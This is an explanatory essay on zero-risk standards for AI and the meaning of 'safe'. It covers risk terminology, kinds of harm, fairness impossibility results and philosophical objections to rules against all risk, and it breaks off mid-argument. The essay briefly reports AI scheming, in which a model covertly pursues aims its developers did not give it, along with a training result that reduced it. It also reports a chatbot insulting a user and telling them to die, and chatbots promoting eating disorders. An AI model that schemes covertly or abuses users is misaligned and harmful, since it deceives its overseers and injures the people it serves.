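# Can AI Be Required to Be Absolutely Safe? Zero-Risk Standards and the Meaning of "Safe"

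## What an absolute safety requirement asks for

An absolute safety requirement allows no trade-off between safety and cost, convenience or benefit. Some researchers and members of the public demand this of artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers and regulators usually ask for less, and they call a system safe when the remaining danger is low enough to accept.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI, but ultimately not 100% safe AI", and that anything under 100 percent is too little for a technology that could end humanity. Safety engineers tend to accept that AI can't be 100 percent safe and find this unremarkable, because they think no technology is perfectly safe and their profession has never used "safe" to mean that. The two main international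 standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote in their *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), "There can be no absolute safety."

So both sides expect AI to fall short of perfect safety. They disagree about how much that matters, partly because they use "safe" for several different requirements.

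### Harm, hazard and risk

A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm, such as a hot ring on a kitchen hob. Harm is the damage or wrong itself, such as a burned hand. It can fall on people, property, the environment or society, and people dispute which of these kinds should count. The hot ring burns nobody while the kitchen is empty, but it can when a toddler comes within reach, which standards writers call a hazardous situation. Engineers now apply this chain from hazard to harm to AI as well. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a paper on robots that take their instructions from language models, starts from hot surfaces, sharp edges and heavy loads, and gives each hazard a type, a source and a severity from negligible to critical.

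Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the current edition of the 1990 guidelines, breaks down the likelihood. For example, a toddler's chance of being burned on a stove depends on how often she is near a hot ring, how often she then reaches up, and whether a parent is close enough to pull her away.

Parents can lower the risk by following the guide's order, which is to change the design first (an induction hob, which heats the pan directly), then add guards (a rail along the front), and only then rely on warnings. Design comes first because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. The boiling soup can still burn someone after all these steps, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. It becomes an acceptable risk when a responsible body judges it tolerable for a stated use. The terms are not always used this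 way, though. SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, notes that "residual risk" sometimes means the amount of risk left over and sometimes the amount permitted.

Some risk also remains in industry, on a larger scale. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, because it exists to handle radioactive material. Their AI example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not give it. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the risk of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A developer who releases the model has accepted the remaining risk, known as residual risk, even if nobody recorded the decision.

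The same method applies to language models, though their hazards are harder to see than a hot ring. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers a case where a model produces biased text that harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as critical, because the text could contribute to physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood as occasional, meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. Khlaaf also warns against calling a system safe because it does what its designers intended, a shortcut she finds common in AI research. A car can move into the correct lane for its turn, exactly as specified, and still force another driver to brake hard. Her safety requirement is therefore that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make anyone travelling at a legal speed brake, accelerate or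 corner at more than two metres per second squared.

### Two senses of "safe"

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, writes in his encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* that "safety" in everyday language often means absolute safety, the certainty that no accident or other harm will occur. In engineering it means relative safety, which makes harm unlikely but not impossible. Hansson considers both concepts useful and blames the confusion between them for many misunderstandings between experts and the public. *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* reports the same confusion at a workshop on biotechnology. Technical researchers there used "safe" to mean that the chance of harm was small enough to accept, while citizens, as one participant put it, "understand safety as the absence of danger".

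The classic statement of the engineering sense of "safe" is *Of Acceptable Risk*, a 1976 book that William Lowrance based on a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. Lowrance defines a thing as safe when people judge its risks acceptable. As Harold L. Davis explained in *Public safety*, an editorial in the September 1976 issue of *Physics Today*, under this definition scientists can estimate how large a risk is, but it is for the public or its representatives to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and so whether the thing is safe.

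The standards bodies adopted both the definition and the division. In 1990 ISO/IEC defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" and separated evaluating risk, which they called an empirical scientific activity, from judging safety, which depends on the society doing the judging. Later editions changed the wording more than the idea. According to *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science*, the second edition defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and the third as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". A note in the third edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and ties both to "the current values of society". The 2023 entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, adds that the line between tolerable and intolerable risk should be drawn case by case.

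Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, applied the definition to AI in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), which defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He credits Lowrance and bases the definition on risk for the usual reason, that people can rarely avoid harm completely. He also insists that acceptability is a social matter, so anyone who calls a risk acceptable must say who accepts it and in exchange for what.

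Among engineers, "safe" has never meant free of all danger, but the evidence on how everyone else uses the word is mixed. The 2014 guide says that the general public often misunderstands "safe" as protected from all hazards, and it advises standards writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". But *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015), a study of how people use these words in ordinary English, found "safe" frequently in the comparative. People say that one road is safer than another, which would make little sense if safety were all or nothing.

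The engineering sense also has a weakness, because acceptability depends on what people get in return for the risk, and ordinary judgments of safety mostly do not. A dying patient may sensibly agree to an operation that kills one patient in three, but no surgeon would call that operation safe. Similarly, telling someone who asks whether an AI system is safe that its benefits justify its risks answers a different question.

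### Three readings of "absolute"

People who demand absolute safety can also mean different things by "absolute". Suppose a health service runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and the rule is that it must never give anyone a lethal dose. (Strictly, a lethal answer is only a hazardous event, since the patient may notice the mistake. For simplicity, let the answer itself count as the harm.)

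One reading is zero harm, meaning the chatbot never actually gives a lethal dose. This is a claim about its record, and only the complete record can settle it. The British accident-prevention charity RoSPA relies on the difference between harm and risk when it writes, "Risk is inevitable; accidents are not." A person can live with risk for years without being harmed.

A stronger reading is impossibility of harm, meaning that the chatbot cannot give a lethal dose under any condition. A record without harm does not establish this. The chatbot might misread pounds as kilograms and have caused no harm only because nobody has yet entered a body weight in pounds. It is sensible to require impossibility of some software. Even Yampolskiy grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be checked line by line and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". His pessimism concerns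 the other extreme, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself.

The last reading is a fixed limit, a stated maximum risk that holds whatever compliance costs and whatever competitors do. The health service might allow at most one lethal answer in ten million. This limit permits some risk, so it is consistent with the engineering definition of safety. It is absolute because nobody may bargain over it, and an operator who cannot afford to comply has to switch the system off. British safety regulation often requires instead that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop making improvements once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

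A chatbot can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. Suppose it gives ten million answers and the limit is one lethal answer in ten million. If its true rate is one in five million, it breaks the limit and would give two lethal answers on average, but it still has about a 14 percent chance of giving none (e⁻², if errors occur independently). If its true rate is one in a hundred million, a tenth of the limit, it still has a nearly 10 percent chance of giving at least one lethal answer.

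| Version of the chatbot | Zero harm | Impossibility of harm | Fixed limit of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate 1 in 5 million; no lethal answer happens to occur | Met | Failed | Failed |
| True rate 1 in 100 million; one lethal answer occurs | Failed | Failed | Met |
| Can only print doses from a list that is harmless for anyone who might ask | Met | Met | Met |

The version in the bottom row gets its perfect score because it lacks most of what makes a chatbot useful. The score also depends on the list. If pharmacists wrote the list for adults and a parent asks about a baby, the chatbot could again give a lethal answer.

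An absolute ban differs from all of these because it forbids an act or a use, such as chatbots giving dosing advice, whereas a safety requirement forbids an outcome. Anyone can comply by not offering the service, and an inspector can check compliance without estimating any probability. The ban also does not specify how safe a permitted chatbot must be. Legislators have written both kinds of rule, and a call for "no risk from AI" could mean either.

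### The parts of a complete safety claim

A safety claim that somebody could check has five parts:

> System S, in use U, causes harm H at a rate no higher than t, shown with confidence c.

For the chatbot, a completed claim might read, "Version 3 of the chatbot, when answering adults' questions in English about two hundred listed medicines, gives a lethal dose in no more than one answer in ten million, shown with 95 percent confidence." Changing any part changes the claim, so it would not cover version 4, which is a different system, or use by children, which is a different use.

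Safety engineers already specify some of the parts routinely when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence definition, which Feakins and colleagues quote, requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". That covers S and U. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a model claim for AI on the same pattern, that a system "is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This claim leaves out the harm, the rate and the confidence, which a full safety case would have to supply further down. The paper calls it an "absolute safety claim", which can mislead readers, because "absolute" there means only that the claim makes no comparison with another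 system.

People easily confuse the confidence c with the rate t, but t describes the chatbot, while c describes how well the evidence supports a claim about it. The same claim of one in ten million could rest on a long trial for one chatbot and an afternoon's guesswork for another. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, objects to defining safety simply as low risk because every risk figure is an estimate and the definition leaves out how much the estimator did not know. Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, try to quantify confidence. They take the claim that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" and ask how probable it is that the argument adequately supports it, from 0 for no confidence to 1 for complete confidence. One of the claim's two sub-claims is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks",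 which is far harder to support because it rules out any such risk, not just unacceptable risk.

Four of the five parts can each be taken to an extreme. A person can demand that H cover every kind of harm, that U cover every use anyone might think of, that t be zero, or that c be complete certainty. These demands are separate and differ in difficulty. Requiring that harm be impossible sets t to zero and extends U to every condition. Hansson's everyday sense of absolute safety sets t to zero and c to certainty. A fixed limit leaves t above zero and does not specify c, so a regulator who sets one still has to say how good the evidence must be.

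The sentence "this AI is safe" specifies S and little else. Even S can be vague, since a company may update a model or change the filters around it without changing its name. People can use a general-purpose model in many ways its developer did not specify, and Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid stating a purpose for such models, which leaves U empty. Listeners then fill the gaps with whatever worries them most. An engineer may hear a claim about injuries in tested conditions, and a parent may hear a promise that nothing bad will happen to a child. Neither can measure a rate until someone specifies which harms to count.

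## Physical, environmental and moral harms

Safety engineers have traditionally counted damage to people's health, to property and to the environment as harm. Most of their work has concerned direct physical damage, such as deaths, burns, broken bones and wrecked equipment. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, call the environment's inclusion belated and attribute it to the climate crisis. They also report that over the past two decades engineers have begun to take stress and trauma seriously, for example among air traffic controllers, so the list of harms was already growing before anyone applied it to chatbots.

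The more kinds of harm an absolute requirement covers, the harder it is to meet. A manufacturer might plausibly promise that its robot arm will never crush anyone's hand, but it can't also promise that the arm will never use electricity, put anyone out of work or annoy anyone.

### How "safety" came to cover more

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain the growth of the list with an idea from psychology called concept creep, Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening in the meaning of words for harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also came to cover milder behaviour, such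 as a single or unintended unkind act, which he calls vertical creep.

Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety covers both new kinds of harm and milder harms than engineers used to count. The new kinds are mainly systemic injustice and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Systemic injustice affects whole communities or institutions, as when biased software shapes hiring or propaganda undermines trust in elections. The milder harms are mostly psychological. Engineers used to count trauma but not low mood, and some researchers now want safety tests to measure how a chatbot affects its users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change largely to the technology. A nuclear plant's control system could not flatter people or write fake news stories, so nobody had to ask whether doing so was unsafe.

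Fearnley and Habli's treatment of existential risk as a new kind of harm is open to doubt. Extinction would kill everyone, so it looks like an extreme case of death, a traditional harm. They have a better case for novelty when they point out that the worry also covers futures in which people survive but lose control of their lives.

They don't say whether widening the meaning of safety is good overall. It leads developers to look at more of what a system does and at how different harms interact. It also makes safety cases clearer, because a developer who can't assume that everyone means physical injury has to state which harms the argument covers. But researchers now quarrel over what belongs in the field, and the word may become too vague to use. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty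 much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. A vague concept also makes it easier for companies to present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

### Whether to count psychological and systemic harm

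Earlier in 2025, a University of York group that included Fearnley and Habli proposed adding psychological harm to the traditional list and leaving systemic harm off it (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Risk of What?*, defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which covers everything from passing frustration to a new mental illness.

Fearnley and colleagues take the regulation of social media as their model. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia legislated in 2024 to keep children under 16 off social media. They argue that AI can do similar damage. When someone asked Google's Gemini chatbot a factual question about grandparents who head households, it replied with a string of insults and told the person to die. Dora, an automated assistant that talks to patients by telephone for Britain's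 National Health Service, could do less obvious harm. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out faster.

Fearnley and colleagues think engineers can fit such harms into their existing methods, because psychologists already have ways to assess distress. They illustrate this with a bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, such as an abusive reply from a chatbot. The causes go on the left, each with controls that might prevent the event, such as testing by people who try to provoke the chatbot. The consequences go on the right, with controls that might limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot.

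They doubt that the same methods could handle systemic harm. To find out whether a chatbot would weaken democracy, an engineer would have to predict politics, culture and economics for years ahead, and no test of the chatbot's answers would settle the matter. Like Tasioulas and Albergotti, they worry that safety engineers would end up responsible for every undesirable outcome. They assign systemic harms to "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safe AI, rather than dismissing them.

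Other researchers want the broad definition. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argue that technical work alone can't make advanced AI safe. They call for a sociotechnical approach, which studies the people and institutions around a system as well as the software, and they count threats to human rights, social justice and democracy as safety risks. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute likewise asks the British government for an "expansive" definition, which would include accidents, misuse, structural harms such as the erosion of democratic institutions, and upstream harms such as poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. The institute also argues that a broad definition need not mean neglecting any particular risk, because measures such as testing before release help with many risks at once.

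In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the most developed argument for defining AI safety broadly. They hold that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the harm. One of their reasons is that harms people discuss separately often share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of its training text. Another is that funders who rank projects purely by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than funders who rule out a category in advance. They also object to limiting the field to what engineering methods can handle, because a company could then profess a commitment to safety while ignoring other safety research.

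The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Fearnley and colleagues mostly discuss what an engineer can responsibly assess, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss what funders and policymakers should call safety. One can consistently think that no engineer should certify a chatbot as harmless to democracy and that a government should still worry about the harm. The remaining dispute is partly over the word "safety", but it has practical consequences because what gets called safety affects where money and political attention go.

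Both definitions also depend on the idea of acceptable risk. Fearnley and colleagues can set a low threshold for psychological harm because, on their view, a system that sometimes frustrates people may still be safe if the risk is acceptable. Under a zero-harm standard with the same threshold, a chatbot could not tell a student that her answer is wrong, because that might frustrate her. The more kinds and degrees of harm a definition includes, the less sense it makes to demand zero of all of them, so someone who wants an absolute standard has a reason to limit it to a short list of serious harms.

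Habli and McDermid suggested a compromise in 2024. They would keep the list of final harms short (physical, psychological and environmental) and count other wrongs when they contribute to one of these. If a health-screening system works less well for patients with dark skin, the bias counts because some of those patients will miss treatment. Fake news that erodes confidence in a regulator counts as an indirect cause of harm. Racially biased sentencing fits less well, and Habli and McDermid concede that its direct impact is harder to establish. This is awkward, since giving someone a longer sentence because of their race is a grave wrong whether or not it leads to an injury.

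### Physical harm

Physical harm is the best candidate for a zero standard. As Fearnley and colleagues note, people can usually see and measure it, and almost everyone agrees that it is bad. Some systems also have very little power to cause it. A program that sorts holiday photographs won't physically injure anyone, and a robot can be too light and slow to injure an adult. Cars have more power to cause harm. A small fleet could well go a year without injuries, but nobody can expect that to continue forever on busy roads.

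Doctors and coroners can count injuries and deaths, but it is harder to tell which ones AI caused. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Habli and McDermid recount that the software misjudged what she was and where she was going, and predicted the crash too late to avoid it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and weaknesses in the automated system's design and risk assessment as contributing factors. The two kinds of failure were connected, because people tend to stop paying attention when automation usually works, and Uber's safety culture made this more likely.

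Everyone agrees that one person died. But suppose the law had said that AI must cause no deaths. If only the probable cause counts, Uber's software complied, and if any contributing cause counts, it did not. A company under a zero-death rule would have a strong incentive to argue that a human was to blame. The rule could avoid much of this argument by counting events instead of causes, for example every death in a collision while the automated system was driving. That count would include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, but anyone could check it. (It would still leave out people who came to harm because a system refused to act.)

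Causes are even harder to establish when an AI system may have harmed someone by affecting their mental state. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company denied it. In that case the death is certain and the chatbot's part in it is disputed, but with milder psychological harm even the number of cases is uncertain. Fearnley and colleagues cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which three chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23 percent of prompts about extreme thinness. That figure measures how often the chatbots produced hazardous content, not how many people became ill.

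### Environmental harm

AI can damage the environment by accident or just by running. Suppose an AI system controls the valves at a chemical plant, misreads a sensor and releases solvent into a river. An inspector can measure the spill, and a plant can go years without one, so a requirement of no spills is coherent. It raises much the same questions about causes as a requirement of no road deaths.

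An AI system uses electricity, water, land and materials even when everything works as intended, so its environmental footprint can't be zero. Physics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit of information at room temperature, and real chips use far more. A developer who switches to solar power cuts emissions, but someone still has to mine the metals and manufacture the panels and chips.

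Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at centres that focus on AI grew by 50 percent. The agency projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity. NetNewsLedger's *Large U.S. data centres used up to 99 terawatt-hours in a year* (2026) describes a study of 403 large data centres in the United States, which estimated their combined use at up to 99 TWh in a year. Most of that electricity came from fossil fuels, chiefly natural gas, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Hyperscale Data Centres Consumed Nearly 100 TWh of Power* (2026).

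The most prominent recent figures on water come from *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), by 2030 the water footprint of data centres will equal the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa for a year. The data centres' land footprint will exceed 14,500 square kilometres, about twice the area of greater Jakarta.

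These figures are estimates, and they cover more than AI. The UN report puts electricity use in 2025 at 448 TWh, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026), which is 37 TWh below the IEA's figure. UNRIC attributes its projection of 945 TWh in 2030 to the data centres "powering artificial intelligence", but the IEA gives almost the same number for all data centres, which also store photographs and process payments. Water totals depend on whether they include the water used by power stations as well as the water that cools the servers. Companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing their own data. UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked them in June 2026 to do so and to power all their data centres with renewable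 energy by 2030.

A zero footprint is impossible, so an absolute requirement has to be a fixed limit, or budget, on what a system may use. It matters a lot whether the budget applies to each task or to the total. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If AI answered every conventional internet search with a simple text reply, this would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now. But making videos, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as a simple text reply, and far more people now use AI. A developer could therefore meet a strict budget per query every year while its total consumption kept rising.

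A budget for the total avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how to share it out. For water, it also matters where the limit applies, because a global saving does not help a town whose own supply is running short. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Safety Paradox* that a data centre may raise productivity in distant offices while contributing to a shortage of drinking water nearby. They add that traditional safety methods don't cover whose interests should prevail. An engineer can report how many litres a data centre takes, but whether that amount is acceptable is a political decision, and the people who drink the water have a strong claim to take part in it.

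### Moral harm

Moral harm is a wrong done to someone, even if it doesn't injure them. A qualified applicant is wronged if an employer's software rejects her because of her race, even if she finds a better job the next day. A lonely man is wronged if a chatbot convinces him that it is a human friend, even if he enjoys every conversation and never finds out. A model can wrong a stranger by revealing his medical history, even to someone who soon forgets it. If a care robot talks to an elderly professor as though she were a toddler, that is an indignity even if she laughs.

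Some of these wrongs suit an absolute rule because a developer can describe them in advance. The rule "Never claim to be human when a user sincerely asks" is clear, and an auditor can search a chatbot's conversations for violations. Zero violations is a coherent target, although a language model may still miss it.

People often disagree about what a rule against discrimination should forbid. Suppose a program that sorts job applications favours people without career gaps. It will reject more women than men, because more women take time off to raise children. One person may call this discrimination whatever the employer intended. Another may think it fair if people with gaps do perform worse, and a third may want to know whether the employer could have used a less damaging test. Until they agree, nobody can count the program's discriminatory decisions, let alone show that there were none.

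Victims can't always report moral harms, because they may not know they were harmed. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and a pattern of discrimination appears only when someone compares many applicants. People who never learn that a chatbot deceived them or that a model leaked their data will not complain. A developer may therefore have caused serious moral harm even if it has received no complaints.

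It is also less clear who should judge. A coroner can establish that someone died, but no similar official can establish that a chatbot's joke demeaned somebody. Courts and regulators decide the cases the law covers, and people still argue about the rest. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute urged the British government to address this in its planned AI law, including who decides what "safe AI" means.

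A system that caused no moral harm could still raise other moral questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety broadly but leave out questions about power and legitimacy. For example, if a city used an AI system to allocate housing, residents could object that nobody had authorised it to decide, even if it wronged none of the applicants.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Zero unfairness is sometimes mathematically impossible. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both findings could be true at once. The statistician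 Alexandra Chouldechova and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, with his colleagues, separately showed why they usually will be.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants. The base rate, meaning the share who will reoffend, is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. A program flags defendants as dangerous with the same precision and miss rate for both groups. Its precision is 80 percent, meaning that four out of five people it flags do reoffend. Its miss rate is 20 percent, meaning that it fails to flag one in five of those who reoffend.

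| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (80 percent) | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged defendants, given 80 percent precision | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged defendants who will not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| All defendants who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20 percent | 40/800 = 5 percent |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people whom the program flags. A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a false flag as a harmless person in group B, although the program has the same precision and the same miss rate in both. Chouldechova expressed the relationship as a formula:

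> false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the base rate differs. When base rates differ, a program that flags some people correctly can equalise all three measures only if it never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved a related result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They required the probabilities to be accurate within each group, and the average probability to be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and also among people who don't. No program can meet all of these conditions unless the base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly.

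A law that required zero difference on all of these measures would therefore be impossible to satisfy in almost every real case. More data would not help unless it removed all errors. Replacing the program with a judge would not help either, because the same arithmetic applies to human decisions.

Despite this result, a developer can still equalise some of the measures and let another differ. If the program had a miss rate of 20 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, its precision would stay at 80 percent in group A but fall to 50 percent in group B, where it would flag 160 people correctly and 160 wrongly. A developer can also narrow the gap in false-positive rates by reducing the program's errors. If precision rose to 95 percent in both groups and the miss rates stayed the same, the false-positive rates would be about 4 percent and 1 percent, so the gap would fall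 from 15 percentage points to about 3. A regulator could set a fixed limit on the gap, even though it could not require every gap to be zero.

The base rates may also be wrong. Courts usually know who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, part of the difference between 50 and 20 percent may reflect policing rather than behaviour. The arithmetic holds for any recorded rates, so we can't use it to check whether the data are fair.

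Some philosophers also reply that fairness never required all of these measures to be equal. In 2021, Brian Hedden gave the example of people in two rooms who each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A program predicts heads whenever that chance is above half. It treats identical coins identically and uses all the relevant information, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. But if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, its error rates will usually differ between them. Hedden concluded that unequal error rates don't by themselves show that a program is unfair. Of the statistical measures he considered, the only one he thought fairness might require was that a given score mean the same thing in every group.

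If he is right, most of the proposed requirements of fairness are not requirements, so nobody has to choose between them. His example is a weaker guide for courts, though, because the coins have their chances printed on them, while a defendant's record may partly reflect how the police and earlier courts treated people like him. A harmless defendant in group A could reasonably say that his group's false-positive rate matters more to him than the program's precision, and a future victim could say the same about the miss rate. A legislator who wants to ban unfair scores has to decide which of these complaints the law should recognise.

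## Whether a rule against all risk is coherent

A demand for absolute safety can also be a rule about how to act: "never do anything that might harm someone". Engineers usually call such a rule impractical. Philosophers have made the stronger claim that people would break it whatever they did. The philosophers mostly discuss drivers, judges and soldiers, but their arguments apply equally to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

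### The paralysis objection

A rule against all risk would forbid you to drive a friend to the airport, because there is a very small chance you would hit a pedestrian. It would also forbid you to cycle there, since you might knock someone over, or to stay at home and cook, since you might start a fire. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Robert Nozick raised it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by asking how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before it counts as a violation. If any chance counts, the rule "would make human society impossible", as Hansson writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004).

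If a rule against all risk covers only harm that people cause by acting, you could perhaps comply by lying in bed all day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* grants this possibility but calls the demand clearly excessive. People who want safety usually care about preventable harm too. If the rule covers that, it also forbids staying in bed, because a neighbour might collapse on the stairs with nobody there to help. Every option then carries some risk, so the rule forbids them all. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gets the same result for promises. Whatever you do today, you might be breaking a promise you have forgotten, so if an absolute duty to keep promises tolerates no risk of breaking one, every action is wrong.

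A rule against all risk does not contradict itself, and we can imagine a world in which people comply with it. But a rule of action should separate what people may do from what they may not, and in our world this rule forbids everything, because every option carries some risk.

A defender could soften the rule to "always choose the option with the least risk to life". Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor with three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 20 percent, 1 percent and one in a hundred million. The strict rule forbids all three, while the softened rule tells the doctor to use the third. But the softened rule also forbids driving to the pharmacy for a friend with a headache, because the drive might kill someone and the headache won't. It would still forbid the drive if a million people had headaches.

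A defender could instead forbid only actions that are certain to cause harm. Huemer replies that almost nothing is certain, so this rule would almost never apply. He illustrates the dilemma with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts could never convict anyone if they required absolute certainty of guilt, but if they accept less than certainty, they will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials, and the legislators who set up the system know this.

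Hansson's solution starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and he asks what justifies overriding it. He first considers allowing a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs it, but this would let a factory poison its neighbours if enough customers elsewhere gained. He then considers requiring a greater benefit for the person at risk, but this would stop all road traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive. She does gain from a system in which she may drive too, or in which other people's risky work supplies things she needs. Hansson therefore proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which that person also benefits. He includes "equitable" to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and gains only slightly from it.

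Hansson calls this proposal preliminary, and he leaves open what counts as a fair share of the benefits. It still explains why most people accept ordinary traffic and object to a factory that pollutes one village for everyone else's benefit. It also makes the person at risk central, so a developer could not justify exposing her to a faulty chatbot just by pointing to the total benefits. (Regulators who use cost-benefit methods often do add up the totals.)

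### Forbidding only risks above a threshold

The natural way to fix the rule is to forbid only risks above some threshold. For example, an action might be wrong if it has more than a 0.1 percent chance of killing an innocent person, no matter how much good it would do.

Critics ask why the probability threshold should be 0.1 percent rather than 0.2. Nozick thought a theory of rights could not answer this, because on the traditional view even stealing a pin violates someone's rights. If the theory sets no minimum size for a harm, it is hard to see how it could set a minimum probability. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm need not be treated like a small harm that is certain, but he agrees that the threshold would have to come from outside the theory.

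Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a probability threshold instead of choosing one. Suppose you have a ticket for this afternoon's game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. For someone who thinks promises are absolute, the worst outcome is breaking one. Painting without having promised is better, going to the game without having promised is better still, and keeping a promise is best. If there is a 50 percent chance that you promised, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level of this ranking, and more likely to reach some. You therefore have no good reason to choose the game. If the chance is 49 percent, the argument no longer works, because the game gives you a 51 percent chance of an outcome at least as good as going without having promised, and painting gives you only 49 percent.

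This threshold is principled but far too lax for serious harms. Tarsney agrees that a judge should worry about punishing someone who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent. His argument shows that some risks are too high for an absolutist to take, but it doesn't establish how far below this threshold the limit should be.

### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a problem with every threshold between zero and certainty. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. You believe that you should kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but that it is absolutely wrong to kill someone who endangers them by accident. You can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

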